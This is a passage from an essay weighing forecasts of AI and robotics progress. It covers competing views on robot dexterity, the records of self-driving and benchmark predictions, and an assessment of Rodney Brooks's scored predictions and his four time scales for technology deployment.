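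Another view is that software and robotics will advance together, because both increasingly use the same general models. Google DeepMind's robots use Gemini, so each better version of Gemini may also produce a better robot. Metaculus's members seem closer to this view. Their median forecast is that a system will pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car in six years, so they can't expect robot hands to stay clumsy for decades. The weakness of this view is that better general models have improved robots' understanding of a scene more reliably than their grip.

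The third view is that progress in physical work will stay slow for decades even if software advances quickly. Brooks is its best-known defender, and Lee's 50-year median for self-sufficient AI also fits this view. They blame poor reliability, the cost of hardware and the effort of installing machines at one site after another, and Brooks adds the shortage of touch data. Better software would help with only some of these problems.

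So far, software has advanced faster than robots. The first and third views both predict this for the next few years, so it doesn't help us choose between them. They differ on what will happen once AI can do most AI research. Robots should then catch up quickly if a lack of better ideas is holding them back, but they won't if the delay comes from building factories, running tests and getting permission. The second view is easier to test now. If it is right, robots should keep becoming much more reliable at unfamiliar tasks before AI research is automated, and independent tests in ordinary homes would show this.

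### How accurate were earlier predictions?

Industry predictions about self-driving cars have a poor record. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services in 2021, but it never launched one. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In September 2026 Tesla said that its cars had driven their first million unsupervised miles.

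Sceptics have also been wrong about robots. State of AI, which publishes yearly forecasts and later scores them, predicted that investment in humanoids would fall as companies struggled to find customers. Instead, it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The sceptics may still be right that companies will struggle to find customers, but they were wrong to assume that investors would wait for those customers to appear.

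In recent years, AI has usually progressed faster in software and mathematics than forecasters expected. In 2025, FRI's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the fourth and hardest tier.

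The panel's forecast for programming may also prove too slow. In spring 2026 the median expert expected a model to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Before the survey closed, METR had measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from there. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, that would take about ten months, so a model should reach eight hours by the end of 2027 unless progress slows.

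*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that taking the leaders' six-month predictions and allowing six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate. He says his own March 2025 forecast also underestimated progress.

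Someone who added up to a year to company leaders' predictions about self-driving cars would still have expected the cars far too soon. A forecaster's record in one domain may therefore be a bad guide to their accuracy in another. Superforecasters were too cautious about AI's progress, but Mayland's caution about regulators and city-by-city expansion has helped his robotaxi forecasts so far.

### How well has Brooks done?

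On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions, and he has scored them every year since. Most give a year before which something will not happen, marked "NET" for "no earlier than". Some also give a year by which it will happen. In his latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled seven more, some up to 18 months early because he sees no chance of a surprise.

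| Prediction made in 2018 | Date | Brooks's comment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Right, because Waymo can't expand fast enough in 2027 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | Right, because nobody has solidly demonstrated even one such task |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Deployed not before 2028 | Right, because there has been no plausible demonstration |
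| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration not before 2026, product not before 2030 | No demonstration yet, so the product dates are "in real danger" |
| Generally available dexterous robot hands | Not before 2030, but by 2040 | Still open |
| A city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | Not before 2027, but by 2031 | The first date is safe and the second in "grave danger" |

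Brooks was right to resist the enthusiasm of 2018, and he now thinks he was too optimistic about robots. He had expected an ageing population to attract funding for research on care robots, but it didn't. He also has practical experience with robots in homes, because a company he co-founded has sold 55 million cleaning robots.

Still, it is much easier to be right about a "no earlier than" prediction than to predict a date. "Not before 2028" is correct if the robot arrives in 2028, in 2080 or never. Such predictions show that other people were too optimistic, but not that Brooks knows when anything will happen. His "by" dates are a better test. He missed one this year, for regular tourist flights to the edge of space, and expects to miss the one on city bans.

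His scoring also depends on what he counts as driverless. He argues that Waymo has not delivered what companies originally promised, because remote staff can give its cars instructions and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. He relaxed this standard and counted Waymo for his prediction about 50 cities, which made that prediction harder to get right. He also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. He treats this prediction as unresolved, although Waymo's service already looks very much like such a service. If remote help is allowed here too, his prediction was wrong by years.

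Waymo has also expanded faster than he expected. A few months ago, he thought it would reach ten major cities in 2026, but it had opened in 15 by September. Going from 15 to 50 by the end of 2027 would still be extraordinary, so his prediction will probably hold.

### Do new technologies always take decades?

Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that predictions generally fail because people confuse four processes that run at very different speeds. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years, and sometimes far longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Improvements may then arrive every six months, which makes the whole field seem fast. Hype can spread within a year. Large-scale deployment takes 20 years or more even for software, and reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of continuous deployment.

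His research example is neural networks. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of neurons in 1943, and a version close to today's was established by 1960. Neural networks became the dominant method for labelling images in 2012, and large language models followed about a decade later. His hardware example is his own experience with self-driving cars. In 1987 he saw a talk about one that drove on a motorway near Munich, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. He took a Waymo the night before he wrote the essay, but it dropped him at the wrong place after he had spent 20 minutes on a call with customer support.

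The scheme explains how robot demonstrations can improve every few months while factories are still asking for robots that work. It is less convincing about software. Brooks supports his figure of 20 years with the example of Unix, an operating system begun in 1969. Microsoft adopted Linux, its free descendant, only in 2012. But hundreds of millions of people were using chat assistants every week within four years of ChatGPT's release. Brooks could fairly answer that his figure is about businesses, and that trying an assistant is easier than reorganising a company around one. Even so, chat assistants have spread the fastest of these technologies, and they are the closest to general AI.

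A reader asked whether these cycles are getting shorter. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had also made in all his earlier examples. His reply is a good reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't answer Davidson and Hadshar, who give a specific reason for a change. In all of Brooks's examples, people did the research, built the factories and persuaded the customers. If AI did most of that work, his examples would be a poor guide to how long it would take.

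On Brooks's scale, driverless taxis are at the start of large-scale deployment, while dexterous hands are still a research problem. He expects such hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040, and says that software takes 20 years to spread and hardware takes longer. On those figures, robots with good hands would not be common until the 2050s at the earliest.
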